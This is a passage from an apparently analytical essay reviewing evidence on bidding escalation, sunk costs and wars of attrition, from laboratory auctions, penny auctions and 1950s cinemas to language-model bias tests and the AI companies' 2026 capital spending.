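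Some pairs stopped escalating. In one pair of teams, each of the last six auctions ended with a single bid of 10 cents. In one pair of individuals, each of the last seven auctions ended when one person bid the whole euro and the other did not respond, which left neither with a profit. By the final rounds, according to the published version (2019), individuals did nearly as well as teams. Morone and colleagues report that teams bid significantly less overall. But their tests treat the 80 auctions in each condition as independent, although only eight pairs produced them, so the teams' advantage is less certain than the tests suggest.

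Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, ran a much larger experiment online, with 1,395 people in Britain. They call their game an all-pay auction, but it works like a two-person dollar auction. The players openly raise their bids in steps of five points for a prize of 100, and both pay. Each participant played 30 rounds against the same opponent, either another person or a computer program.

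For the typical pair, the winning bid averaged 50 points, but it averaged more than the prize in 14% of pairs and at least twice the prize in 4%. Bids fell over the 30 rounds, but both players finished with a gain in only 15% of the all-human pairs. Some of those pairs had tacitly settled into taking turns to win with low bids.

Players could also raise their own bid when they were already ahead, and these raises made up a little over half of what the typical participant added to the price. Shubik's reasoning doesn't explain this, because a leader has no lost position to recover. Leaders may have hoped to scare off their rival. But the players who pushed the price past 100 points were mainly those who were behind, as the paradox predicts.

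The payment rule may have encouraged the worst cases. A prize was worth only 20 pence, and a player whose final balance was negative lost nothing beyond the bonus. A player with a balance far below zero could therefore keep bidding almost for free.

### Sealed all-pay auctions

*Less fighting than expected* (Hörisch and Kirchkamp, 2008) lists five earlier experiments with sealed all-pay auctions, four of which found overbidding. In one of those four, Gneezy and Smorodinsky had groups of four, eight or twelve people bid against each other ten times. The exception, by Potters, de Vries and van Winden, had only two bidders in each auction, while the others had at least four.

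We would expect this if overbidding came largely from confusion. If two confused bidders competing for $100 each pick a bid between zero and $100 at random, they spend a total of $100 on average, because random bidding is the equilibrium for two bidders. Five such bidders would spend a total of $250 on average. Hörisch and Kirchkamp mention a more careful model of imperfectly rational bidders, by Anderson, Goeree and Holt, which also predicts more overbidding when there are more bidders. However, the five experiments are a weak test of this explanation because they also differ in other ways.

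*An experimental investigation of overdissipation in the all pay auction* found that repetition alone reduced overbidding but did not eliminate it, and that people often made bids that were certain to lose money. Bids reached the equilibrium level when repetition was combined with active participation.

Not everyone overbids. *Rent Seeking with Regretful Agents* summarizes earlier work as showing that, when valuations are private, only bidders with high valuations tend to overbid. Müller and Schotter found a similar split in an experiment where bidding cost some people more than others. Those with high costs bid too little or gave up, while those with low costs bid too much.

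Overbidding was also common in Tullock contests, in which a higher bid only improves the odds of winning. Of the ten experiments that Hörisch and Kirchkamp list, seven found overbidding, two found bids close to equilibrium and one found underbidding.

### Wars of attrition

Hörisch and Kirchkamp expected to find overbidding in wars of attrition as well. They had 282 people at the University of Mannheim play 24 rounds each for a prize of 100 points. Each participant knew their own cost per second but only the range of their rival's. In most sessions, participants watched a clock and their rising costs, and pressed a button to quit. In others, they set a limit in advance and the computer calculated the result immediately. A third group played a sealed all-pay auction.

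| Two bidders with private costs | Bids compared with equilibrium | Total spending compared with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| War of attrition, running clock | 18% lower | 21% lower |
| War of attrition, limits set in advance | 8% lower* | 11% lower |
| Sealed all-pay auction | 13% higher* | 4% lower* |

The differences marked with an asterisk could be due to chance, but the underbidding with a running clock is too large for that, and it surprised Hörisch and Kirchkamp. They checked whether people were colluding with opponents they would meet again, but bids were just as low when opponents changed every round. They also found no trend over the 24 rounds, so participants weren't learning to fight longer.

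Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, tested Fudenberg and Tirole's model of two firms in a market that is too small for both. 190 people at two American universities each played 20 rounds, with a new opponent every time. A firm earned 100 points a second while its rival stayed and 400 once it was alone, minus a private cost that usually exceeded 100. A firm that left could not return. Participants' pay depended on one randomly chosen round and averaged about $15.

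In the last ten rounds, the higher-cost firm left first in 76% of pairs and the lower-cost firm in 18%. In the other 6%, the round ended before either firm left. When the two costs were far apart, the higher-cost firm almost always left first. The median difference between actual and predicted quitting times was zero, and participants earned about what the equilibrium predicted. They can't have solved the model's differential equations in their heads, so they must have used a simpler rule of thumb that led to similar quitting times.

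Oprea and colleagues also varied the range from which they drew the costs. The chance that a rival could profitably stay forever was under 2% with the narrow range and about 14% with the wide one. Wars ended sooner with the wide range, as the theory predicts, which supports the earlier argument that players give up faster when a rival may never quit.

Participants behaved the same whether staying in the market meant losing money or only missing out on earnings elsewhere, although psychologists have often found that people treat the two differently when they decide alone.

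People do fight too long in some wars of attrition. Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman studied groups of three in which one person had to pay for something that would benefit everyone. All three knew each other's costs, and in equilibrium one particular player should have volunteered immediately. Oprea and colleagues report that this player did so only 41% of the time, which counts against models in which the weaker side gives way at the start. People seem better at judging when a fight has become too expensive for them than at working out in advance that they will lose it.

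### Why people overbid in some games and not in others

Part of the answer is that bids in the two games are compared with different equilibria. In the cheapest equilibrium of a dollar auction, the second bidder never responds, so any bidding war counts as overbidding. The equilibrium of a war of attrition can itself involve long, costly fights, so a player can hold out for a long time and still be underbidding.

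Attitudes to risk may explain some of the remaining difference. Hörisch and Kirchkamp show that risk aversion lowers every bid in a war of attrition. In a sealed all-pay auction, it lowers the bids of weak bidders, who will probably lose, but can raise the bids of the strongest, who don't want to miss a likely win by bidding slightly too little. This fits both the low bids in their own war-of-attrition experiments and the split Müller and Schotter found.

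Risk aversion can't explain bidding too much in a war of attrition. *Spite vs. risk* (Kirchkamp and Mill, 2021) compares it with spite as an explanation for bids in a sealed version, where both sides set their limits in advance and pay the lower bid. The experiment measured participants' spite and risk aversion as well as their bids. Spite was a convincing explanation for the bids in this auction. In an ordinary first-price auction, where losers pay nothing, risk aversion seemed to Kirchkamp and Mill to be the better predictor.

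Under their formula, a little spite could make people hold out much longer. In Nalebuff and Riley's example with private valuations, a rival who values the prize at $50 plans to hold out for 19 days. If losers also suffer a quarter of whatever the winner gains, the same rival plans to hold out for 30 days. Only people with extremely high valuations would quit sooner than they would without spite.

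Economists have proposed other motives, including the joy of winning and the fear of regretting a bid that was too low. Kirchkamp and Mill cite evidence against both, including a large replication that did not find the effect of anticipated regret reported in earlier experiments. Most of that evidence comes from auctions in which only the winner pays, so it doesn't rule out either motive in dollar auctions, where winning is more of a public triumph. Migheli, who found no escalation in a modified dollar auction, thought some participants were willing to pay more than the coin was worth for the glory of winning it.

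The moves available to players probably matter too. A bidder in a dollar auction can always retake the lead with one small raise, and Ferraz and Houf's participants often raised when they were already leading. Neither is possible in a war of attrition, because nobody is ahead. If this difference matters, AI labs are more likely to overbid when their competition resembles a dollar auction, with visible rankings and a new model that can retake first place, than when they are quietly losing money and waiting for each other to quit. No experiment has compared the two games with everything else held equal.

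### Rivals described as machines

Ferraz and Houf mainly asked whether people bid differently against a machine, or against an opponent they believe might be one. Participants read different descriptions of their opponents, all of them true. Some read that their opponent was a person, some that it was an AI "trained to imitate humans", and some that it was an AI "trained to play optimally". Others read that it might be either of two types, that it was an unspecified AI, or simply that it was "an opponent".

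Describing the opponent as a human raised the typical winning bid by about 7 points compared with saying only "an opponent", and describing it as an optimal AI lowered the bid by about 9, after controlling for who the opponent really was. Describing it as "an AI" or as an AI that imitates humans had no detectable effect. So the idea of a very good player made people more cautious, but not the idea of a machine in itself. The descriptions mainly changed how often participants raised while ahead, so participants may have seen no point in trying to intimidate an optimal AI.

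Participants don't seem to have needed to believe the description of their opponent for it to have an effect. After the last round, 61% of those who had read that their opponent was definitely human wrongly guessed that it was an AI, though what they believed while bidding is unknown. Ferraz and Houf also ran each condition as a separate session, some weeks apart, so other differences between the sessions could have contributed.

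The two machines were small neural networks, not language models, trained on the bids of 206 human pairs. Winning bids were about 9 points lower against either machine than against a person. Both sides finished ahead in only 5% of human-machine pairs, perhaps because the training data contained few truces. The networks never quit when they were only one step behind, so a person could beat them only by raising while ahead. This alone may explain why people raised while ahead much more often against the machines, and a differently built AI could produce the opposite result.

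### People and language models in an AI race

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) found no published comparison of people and language models in all-pay auctions or Tullock contests. Results from ordinary auctions suggest that models don't simply copy human mistakes. In second-price auctions, where only the winner pays, people tend to bid more than the item is worth to them. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested five older models, and three of them usually bid less than the item's value.

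*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) bases its comparison on a game in which two companies race to develop AI. In each round, each company chooses Safe, which moves it forward one step, or Unsafe, which moves it forward one and a half. Unsafe also earns more in that round, whatever the rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The company ahead at the end wins 100 points, or the two split the prize if they are level.

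The winner, but not the loser, may lose everything, including what it earned during the game. The probability of this is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

In a nine-round race with the 90% maximum, two companies that always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, it wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of losing it, and can expect about 99 points. If both always choose Unsafe, they can expect about 7 points each. As in an all-pay auction, a player needs only a slight lead to win, but the expected gain shrinks if the rival responds by escalating too.

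The human results come from 340 people in an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han. The language models played against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54%, and three Gemini models from 73% to 83%.

People also differed from one another far more than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People produced all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two. A model can therefore match the human average while behaving very differently from people.

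The best predictor of a person's choice was the rival's previous move. People were more likely to choose Unsafe after the rival had done so, and when they were behind. They seemed less sensitive to danger than theory suggests. An evolutionary model of the game predicts 98% Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 60% and only 2% at 90%, but Domingos and Han found no clear difference between the people who played those two versions.

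Some models responded mostly to the rival, some to the size of the gap and some to the level of risk. The wording of the prompt could also matter a great deal. When GPT-5-nano was leading in races with three to five players, it chose Unsafe 6% of the time if the prompt described a cautious executive and 63% of the time if it described a risk-loving one.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. The larger models may well understand the game better, but we can't tell from their choices alone.

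### From small stakes to boards and governments

People overbid in these experiments even though the prizes were tiny. The rules of a contest can therefore be enough to produce escalation when no careers, companies or national interests depend on the result. The effect could be smaller or larger when a board is deciding whether to spend billions. Its members have advisers and months to think, which should reduce mistakes, but they also have reputations to protect, unlike a student bidding for a euro.

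Boards and cabinets also decide as groups, and it isn't clear that groups bid more carefully than individuals. Besides the Bari experiment with teams, there is *Teams and Individuals in Standard Auction Formats* (Karmeliuk and Kocher, 2021), which found that individuals overbid more than teams in first-price auctions. But Morone and colleagues cite an experiment by Sutter and others in which groups of three overpaid more often than individuals in ascending auctions.

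A bigger problem for the comparison is that participants gained experience by playing the same game ten, twenty or thirty times. The good results in Oprea and colleagues' experiment come from the second half of the session. An AI lab can learn from each new model it releases, but a race to AGI may happen only once. If so, the early rounds are the better guide, and in dollar auctions those rounds cost participants the most.

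Participants also knew exactly what the prize was worth, which companies don't. If companies are spending too much because they overestimate the profits from AGI, experiments with a fixed prize can't detect it. Finally, most real bidders are spending somebody else's money. Ferraz and Houf's participants kept their gains but didn't have to pay for a negative balance, so they may have been more like managers with patient investors than like owners.

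## Sunk costs: experiments and auction data

The Bari participant who raised to €1.10 was weighing future losses, so the raise isn't evidence that the 90 cents already spent had any influence. To detect such an influence, researchers need to compare people who have spent different amounts but face the same future costs and returns. Suppose two companies each need another $1 million to finish a product that will earn $800,000. One has already spent $9 million and the other $1 million. Both should stop, since finishing would lose each of them a further $200,000. If companies that have spent $9 million carry on more often than companies that have spent $1 million, the money already spent is influencing them, which is called the sunk-cost effect.

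Outside the laboratory, those who have spent more nearly always differ in other ways too. The company that has spent $9 million is probably closer to finishing, and it probably believed more strongly in the product to begin with. Either difference would make the company more likely to continue even if it ignored the $9 million. In the cleanest tests, researchers therefore randomly assign how much each person has already spent.

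### Failing divisions, theatre tickets and an invisible plane

The organisational psychologist Barry Staw began this line of research in 1976 with a business exercise. Students playing a financial executive chose which of a company's two divisions should get $10 million for research. They then learned how that division had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two divisions. Other students made only the second decision, after a predecessor had made the first. Students whose own choice had failed gave the same division about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave the previously funded division $8 million to $10 million.

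Staw's exercise tests the effect of personal responsibility, not of the amount spent, because the earlier investment was $10 million in every group. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, varied the amount. They randomly assigned the first 60 buyers of season tickets for the Ohio University Theater to pay $15, $13 or $8. After dropping six people who had come as couples, they counted the tickets that the others used. Over the first five plays, buyers who had paid the full $15 used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for those who had paid $13 and 3.29 for those who had paid $8. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

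This is close to an ideal test, because all the buyers had asked for a season ticket before they heard about any discount. But the evidence is thin. The difference is significant at the 5% level only on a one-sided test, and the $7 discount reduced attendance no more than the $2 discount, which is odd if attendance depends on the money spent.

In a questionnaire, Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ski trip to Wisconsin, and then noticed that both were on the same weekend. Although the students read that they would enjoy Wisconsin more, 33 of 61 chose Michigan.

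In Arkes and Blumer's best-known scenario, an airline company is developing a plane that radar can't detect. The project has a budget of $10 million and is 90% complete when a rival starts selling a faster and cheaper plane of the same kind. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the remaining money. When the company had spent nothing yet and could develop such a plane with its last $1 million, only ten of 60 would have gone ahead. Arkes and Blumer worried that a $1 million plane might sound shoddy, so they asked another group about spending $10 million from scratch, and again ten of 60 said yes. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the money already spent, because the finished planes differ in the first and the cost of finishing differs in the second. A better control group would have been offered a plane that was 90% complete and had cost them nothing.

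Arkes and Blumer explain the effect partly with prospect theory, in which each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Losing another $10 would barely bother someone who is already down $100, but winning the $100 back would be a big relief. They cite a finding that bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day, when many gamblers are behind. They also think people carry on to avoid admitting waste.

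*Mnemonomics* (2011) suggests that forgetting can explain why people take sunk costs into account. A manager who can't remember why a project once looked good can still see that the company spent heavily on it, and may sensibly infer that the reasons were strong. In the accompanying experiment, participants favoured projects with high sunk costs when the experimenters restricted what they could remember, and tended to favour those with low sunk costs otherwise.

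### How large and how reliable the effect is

The average sunk-cost effect across about 100 pooled comparisons, from experiments published up to 2013, is half a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from a group with a high sunk cost and one from a group with a low or zero sunk cost, the first would be more inclined to continue about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if sunk costs made no difference. The results vary between experiments by much more than chance would explain.

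The average effect is slightly higher for decisions about using something already bought, such as a theatre ticket, than for decisions about funding an unfinished project, but that gap could be due to chance. The urge to use a purchase seems to fade over time after the payment, as it did with the theatre tickets, while the effect on project funding seems to be stronger when a long time separates the first decision from the later one. Familiarity with economics had no clear effect on either kind of decision.

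Like the radar plane experiment, many of the project experiments don't separate money spent from closeness to completion, so the pooled figure for projects partly measures the effect of being close to completion. In a broader 2012 review of research on escalation of commitment, Sleesman and colleagues treat sunk costs as only one cause of escalation.

Some well-known studies found no effect. Ashraf and colleagues gave randomly chosen households in Zambia a surprise discount on a chemical for purifying water, and those who had paid more didn't use it more. Friedman and colleagues built a computer game in which players paid to sail to an island and then dug for treasure. Most players ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging.

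Staw's result has not replicated well either. FORRT's web page *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists two replications of his experiment. Białek and colleagues failed to reproduce the result in 2021, and Schultze and Schulz-Hardt had mixed results in 2022. So sunk costs probably do have an effect, but it may not appear in a particular setting, and the evidence for the specific claim about personal responsibility is weaker.

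### Penny auctions

Penny auctions provide much more data, and their bidders spend real money. Bidders pay a nonrefundable fee for each bid. A bid makes the bidder the leader and adds a little time to a countdown clock, and whoever leads when the clock runs out wins the item. The winner also pays the auction price, which starts at zero and in most auctions rises slightly with each bid.

*The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* (Augenblick, 2016) analyses 166,000 auctions that Swoopo ran between 2005 and 2009. A bid cost 75 cents in the United States. In equilibrium, a bid must be worth exactly what it costs, and past spending again makes no difference. Suppose the prize is worth $300 and the final price stays at zero, as it did in 18% of Swoopo's auctions. Each bid must then have a 0.25% chance of being the last. This is the fee divided by the value of the prize, the same formula as in the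 war of attrition. On average, the auction lasts 400 bids and brings in $300.

Swoopo took in 51% more than its goods were worth, an average profit of $159 per auction, even though it lost money on slightly more than half of its auctions. Bidders can't simply have overestimated the value of the goods, because Swoopo also held more than 2,000 auctions for cash, and these brought in about twice the amount on offer.

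Bidders may overbid for reasons other than sunk costs, such as enjoying winning or gambling, or underestimating how many rivals they have. Any of these would lead to about the same amount of overbidding throughout an auction, whereas a sunk-cost effect should grow as bidders spend more. In most of the auctions, the chance of the auction ending started close to the equilibrium prediction and then fell further below it as bidding continued. Late in a long auction, people were paying 75 cents for a bid worth 18 to 24 cents. Augenblick also estimated a model that allowed for a taste for risk and for winning. Both explained some of the overbidding, but the estimated effect of sunk costs remained.

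The behaviour of individual bidders also suggests a sunk-cost effect. The chance of leaving after the next bid fell from more than 10% for someone who had placed only a few bids to less than 1% for someone who had placed hundreds. Much of this fall could be selection, with less determined bidders leaving first, as in a war of attrition. Augenblick therefore compared each person's behaviour across auctions. This cut the estimated effect by about two-fifths, but doubling what a person had spent still lowered their chance of leaving after a bid by about 1.9 percentage points. A given percentage increase in past spending influenced bidders nearly as much as the same percentage increase in the item's value, though only about half as much in auctions that did not allow automatic bidding. Money that people had recently lost in other auctions hardly affected their decisions.

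Bidders learned, but very slowly. Beginners lost about 60 cents of every 75-cent bid. The sunk-cost effect came close to zero only among people who had placed between 30,000 and 60,000 bids, which would have cost at least $22,500 at the standard fee. The average user in the detailed data placed about a hundred bids. Augenblick thinks the auctions stayed profitable because new bidders kept arriving. Swoopo's parent company filed for bankruptcy in 2011, but a year later the new market leader was running nearly 17,000 auctions a week.

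The main doubt is that past spending was not randomly assigned. A person may want the same camera more on one day than on another, and so both spend more and stay longer that day. Augenblick acknowledges this problem and points out that bidders who took a break of more than ten minutes were more likely to come back if they had spent more. But bidders who wanted the camera more would also be more likely to come back. Gonçalves and Fonseca (2016), in *Learning through simultaneous play*, likewise found that penny-auction bidders were less likely to drop out the more bids they had placed, which strengthens the evidence for the pattern but does not establish its cause.

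### When it makes sense to continue

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that reacting to sunk costs is often rational, because past spending can provide information, affect a reputation or use up limited money and time.

Information from past failures can favor either continuing or stopping. Suppose a company knows that exactly one of ten sites has oil, and it has drilled nine dry wells. The tenth well is then certain to succeed, so the nine failures are a good reason to continue. If the company doesn't know whether any of the sites has oil, the same nine failures are a reason to stop.

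A manager who abandons projects easily may struggle to recruit people for the next one, and a bidder who seems never to quit may scare off rivals. A company that has spent most of its budget may also be able to afford to finish its current project but not to start a better one.

Continuing can also have option value, meaning that it preserves a choice that would otherwise disappear. If keeping a team together for three months costs $1 million, and there is a 10% chance of learning in that time that the project is worth $20 million, the company should pay, even though it will be disappointed nine times out of ten. An observer who saw only those disappointments might conclude that the company continued because of what it had already spent.

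The studies differ in how well they exclude these reasons.

| Study | Why sunk costs may be responsible | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Theatre tickets | Chance set the price, so it carried no information about the plays | Luck, since only 54 people took part |
| Radar-blank plane | Most students would finish the plane but few would start it | A lower cost of finishing, or a better plane |
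| Staw's exercise | Responsible students gave a failing division more | Concern for their reputation as executives |
| Penny auctions | People stayed longer when they had spent more, even compared with themselves | Wanting the item more on some days, or trying to look stubborn |

The theatre study deals best with the objections, including the one about limited funds. Buyers with discounts had a little more money left for other entertainment, but Arkes and Blumer calculate that the $2 discount came to only six cents a week. In penny auctions, limited funds should make heavy spenders leave sooner, but they stayed longer. Some bidders may have been trying to build a reputation for stubbornness, but if so, it wasn't working well, since late bids lost most of what they cost.

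Sunk-cost reasoning is harder to judge in large projects. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear-industry executive who wanted to start building plants before opponents noticed, because nobody would stop the industry once it had "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". They call this reasoning irrational, but finishing a half-built plant costs less than building a new one, so the executive's plan could work even on people who ignore sunk costs.

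*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a sceptical essay, argues that the convincing examples of the sunk cost fallacy usually involve organisations, and that causes such as competition probably explain them better than psychology does. In an escalation trap, teaching managers to ignore sunk costs would not help much if they were continuing because they expected the rival to quit.

### What has reduced escalation

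In a 1992 laboratory experiment, Itamar Simonson and Staw compared several ways of getting people to stop funding a failing course of action. People were less inclined to continue when they had set a minimum target in advance and committed to changing course if they missed it, or when they were judged on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. If a board will dismiss a manager for losing either $10 million or $20 million, the manager has a reason to gamble the second $10 million on a recovery. If the board judges the quality of the decision instead, the manager can stop at $10 million and explain why.

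Limits set in advance may help less in a contest. In Hörisch and Kirchkamp's war-of-attrition experiments, fixing limits beforehand did not make people quit sooner, though people did not overbid even without them. A limit also helps little if the person who set it can raise it, as bidders in a dollar auction often do.

Staw's original result suggests bringing in a new decision-maker as a remedy for escalation. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this in a working organisation, which few studies have done. They found that making different people responsible for the first decision and later ones reduced escalation under some conditions. But sunk costs may influence a newcomer too. *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* reports eight experiments with 6,076 people, in which participants also responded to money and effort that somebody else had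 put in. A new chief executive could therefore feel bound by a predecessor's spending. Doubts about whether Staw's result replicates further weaken the case for this remedy.

### Tests on language models

Companies may ask language models for advice on these decisions. A model could have picked up the bias from human writing or learned from economics textbooks to avoid it.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's exercise to OpenAI's o4-mini. When the division it had chosen failed, the model gave that division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million, compared with $13 million from Staw's students. When a predecessor had made the failed choice, the model gave $5.18 million, so being responsible slightly reduced the amount it gave. Successful divisions got about $14 million, which shows that the model was mostly following recent performance.

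The other results from Barkett and colleagues are harder to interpret. As an adviser, o4-mini rejected all 500 proposals to put more money into a failing division, which seems sensible. But it also rejected 87% of proposals to move money out of a failing division and supported 86% of proposals to move money out of a successful one, a pattern that careful weighing of costs and benefits wouldn't produce.

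The published figures on group discussion are inconsistent. Two copies of the model reportedly kept funding the failing division in 99% of runs when they discussed the decision as equals, against 46% when one had the final say and the other only advised. The average share of the money going to one of the divisions is given as 46% and 99% for the two arrangements, but as only 49% overall. The two groups were nearly equal in size, so the overall average should be about 73%. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, so the 99% is not safe to rely on.

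In their last experiment, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for twenty years, and it gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget. The executive also had stock options tied to the division, was getting divorced and had a child's college fees to pay, so funding the division could benefit the executive in future, regardless of past investment. There was also no comparison group without the long history, so this experiment can't show a sunk-cost effect.

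Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran a cleaner test on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model read project descriptions that differed only in whether they included a sentence on the money already invested. Across twelve versions of the test, adding the sentence never changed the share of decisions to continue by more than about two percentage points. The comparable effect in people is around 35 points.

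Memorized textbook answers probably don't explain this result. Some versions used invented projects, and some told the model which bias the experiment was about. In a separate conformity test, telling the same model that it was taking part in a famous experiment raised its rate of agreeing with an obviously wrong majority from zero to 83%. When Bose named the bias being tested, the model acted it out in the conformity test but not in the sunk-cost tests.

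However, Bose's prompts stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective, so a model could give the same answer every time just by accepting that statement. The test shows that the model followed clear information despite past spending, but not what it would do when the prospects were uncertain, as they usually are when a board disagrees about whether to stop.

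Differences between models probably matter too. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on management decisions and found each of 30 biases, including the sunk-cost effect, in at least some models. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on three models, including GPT-4o-mini. A group of four biases that includes the sunk-cost effect shifted the models' answers by an average of 3 to 8 points on a 100-point scale, though the average doesn't show how much sunk costs contributed. Warning the models that rules of thumb can mislead made their answers slightly worse.

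The disagreement is therefore smaller than it appears from the headline results. Both o4-mini and gpt-oss-120B abandoned failing projects when they decided alone and had clear information. The high rates of continuing come from experiments with a personal stake in the prompt or with inconsistent figures. All of these tests describe the past investment in a few sentences, and none has an AI agent work on a project for days before deciding whether to abandon it.

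## What companies' spending and exits show

The best measurement of a war of attrition outside the laboratory comes from American cinemas in the 1950s, which competed in thousands of separate local contests at once.

### Cinemas waiting for each other to close

In 1950 fewer than one American household in ten owned a television, and by 1960 almost nine in ten did. Attendance at the average cinema fell by more than a third between 1949 and 1955. Nearly all cinemas had a single screen and mostly fixed costs, so owners couldn't shrink the business to match demand. They had to bear the losses or close, and a cinema that closed left its customers to its rivals.

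Takahashi followed 9,768 cinemas in 2,606 counties over those years, and about 19% of them closed. The share that closed was 9.5% in counties with one cinema, 13.7% in those with two and 15.1% in those with three. This fits a war of attrition, in which a cinema with many rivals is unlikely to be among the survivors and so gives up sooner. Lower profits in crowded markets could produce the same pattern.

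A cinema that stays open may be waiting for its rival to close, or it may still be making money. To separate the two, Takahashi first used the number of cinemas that each county supported before television to estimate how much rivals cut into one another's profits. Closings in one-cinema counties, where the owner had nobody to outlast, showed how quickly television eroded demand. From these estimates, Takahashi could work out when cinemas with rivals would have closed if they had behaved differently. The number of closings in the first three years helped show how much waiting was going on.

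On average, cinemas closed 2.7 years later than they would have if the owners in each county had maximised their joint profit. Only 3.7% of that delay, about five weeks, came from owners who ran at a loss in the hope that a rival with unknown costs would give up first. The rest would have occurred even if all the owners had known one another's costs and none had run at a loss.

To see why, suppose a lone cinema takes $100 a week and each of two rivals takes $85, close to the ratio Takahashi estimated. If one rival closes, their combined takings fall by only $70, because the survivor takes $15 more. If staying open costs each owner $75 a week, including what the owner could earn elsewhere, closing one cinema would leave the two owners $5 a week better off in total. But the owner who would have to close still gains $10 a week by staying open, and so stays until takings fall to $75. Most of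 the 2.7 years is delay of this kind. The five weeks come afterwards, when the owner stays open at a loss, taking $74 or $73, because the rival might leave.

The cinemas overbid in the sense that they stayed in the market longer than they would have chosen jointly, but they spent little time in the ruinous standoffs that "war of attrition" suggests. The lost profit was modest, at 4.9% in the median county, and customers may have gained from having more cinemas to choose from.

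Falling demand kept the standoffs short because waiting became more expensive every month while the prize shrank. When Takahashi reran the model with demand fixed at its starting level, the delay caused by private information in two-cinema counties rose from eight weeks to 1.8 years. Demand for AI is growing, so a standoff between labs could last even longer, although the cost of keeping up is also growing.

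The model predicts averages better than it predicts outcomes in individual counties. It predicted the right number of closings in 83% of one-cinema counties, but closing 9.5% of those cinemas at random would do about as well. It also assumes that owners were playing this game, and doesn't test whether they kept cinemas open because of money they had already spent. Such sunk costs are probably not the main explanation, though, because attachment to an expensive building would also have kept open the lone cinemas used as the baseline.

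Takahashi's more recent example is the American bookseller Borders, which lost money from 2006 until its bankruptcy in 2011 but had closed only 17 of its 528 superstores by 2009. Borders and its main rival, Barnes & Noble, had each been waiting to gain business from the other's closures. When Borders failed, analysts expected Barnes & Noble to pick up more than half of the business from the closed stores.

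### What the AI companies are spending

Nobody can repeat the cinema study for frontier AI, because the labs compete in one world market and few have left it. But company accounts do show the size of the bids. The four largest data-centre builders all expect to spend more in 2026 than forecasts at the start of the year suggested.

| Company | 2026 capital spending, as forecast in January | As forecast in October |
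|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

These forecasts come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a running tally of the companies' announcements. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same total. Not all of this spending is for AI, since Amazon's figure also covers its shops and warehouses. The companies have not yet given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely that year unless the industry starts pacing its spending.

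Spending on this scale is using up the companies' cash. Over the twelve months to September 2026, the four together had $62 billion of operating cash left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter, but its capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow. It also sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

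The labs' own figures are harder to interpret. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion on revenue of $17 billion. But $94 billion of the $104 billion that Anthropic lost in the first nine months of the year was an accounting adjustment related to its financing agreements, so the operating loss is a better guide to the cost of the contest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts it at $567 million, after an operating profit in the second quarter.

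OpenAI is losing much more than Anthropic on smaller sales. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to a November 2026 report in The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. OpenAI therefore lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, compared with about three cents at Anthropic, although an adjusted loss leaves out some costs and the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

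Companies have also promised to spend far more than they have spent so far. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months. That total excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Alphabet's commitments total $1.08 trillion and extend past 2031, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026).

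Adding all these numbers together would count some spending more than once. If Amazon buys a chip and rents it to a lab under a long contract, the chip's cost appears in Amazon's capital spending, and the rent appears first in the lab's commitments and later in its operating costs.

### Is the money lost?

Only money that a loser can't get back counts as a bid, so it matters what the AI companies' money buys.

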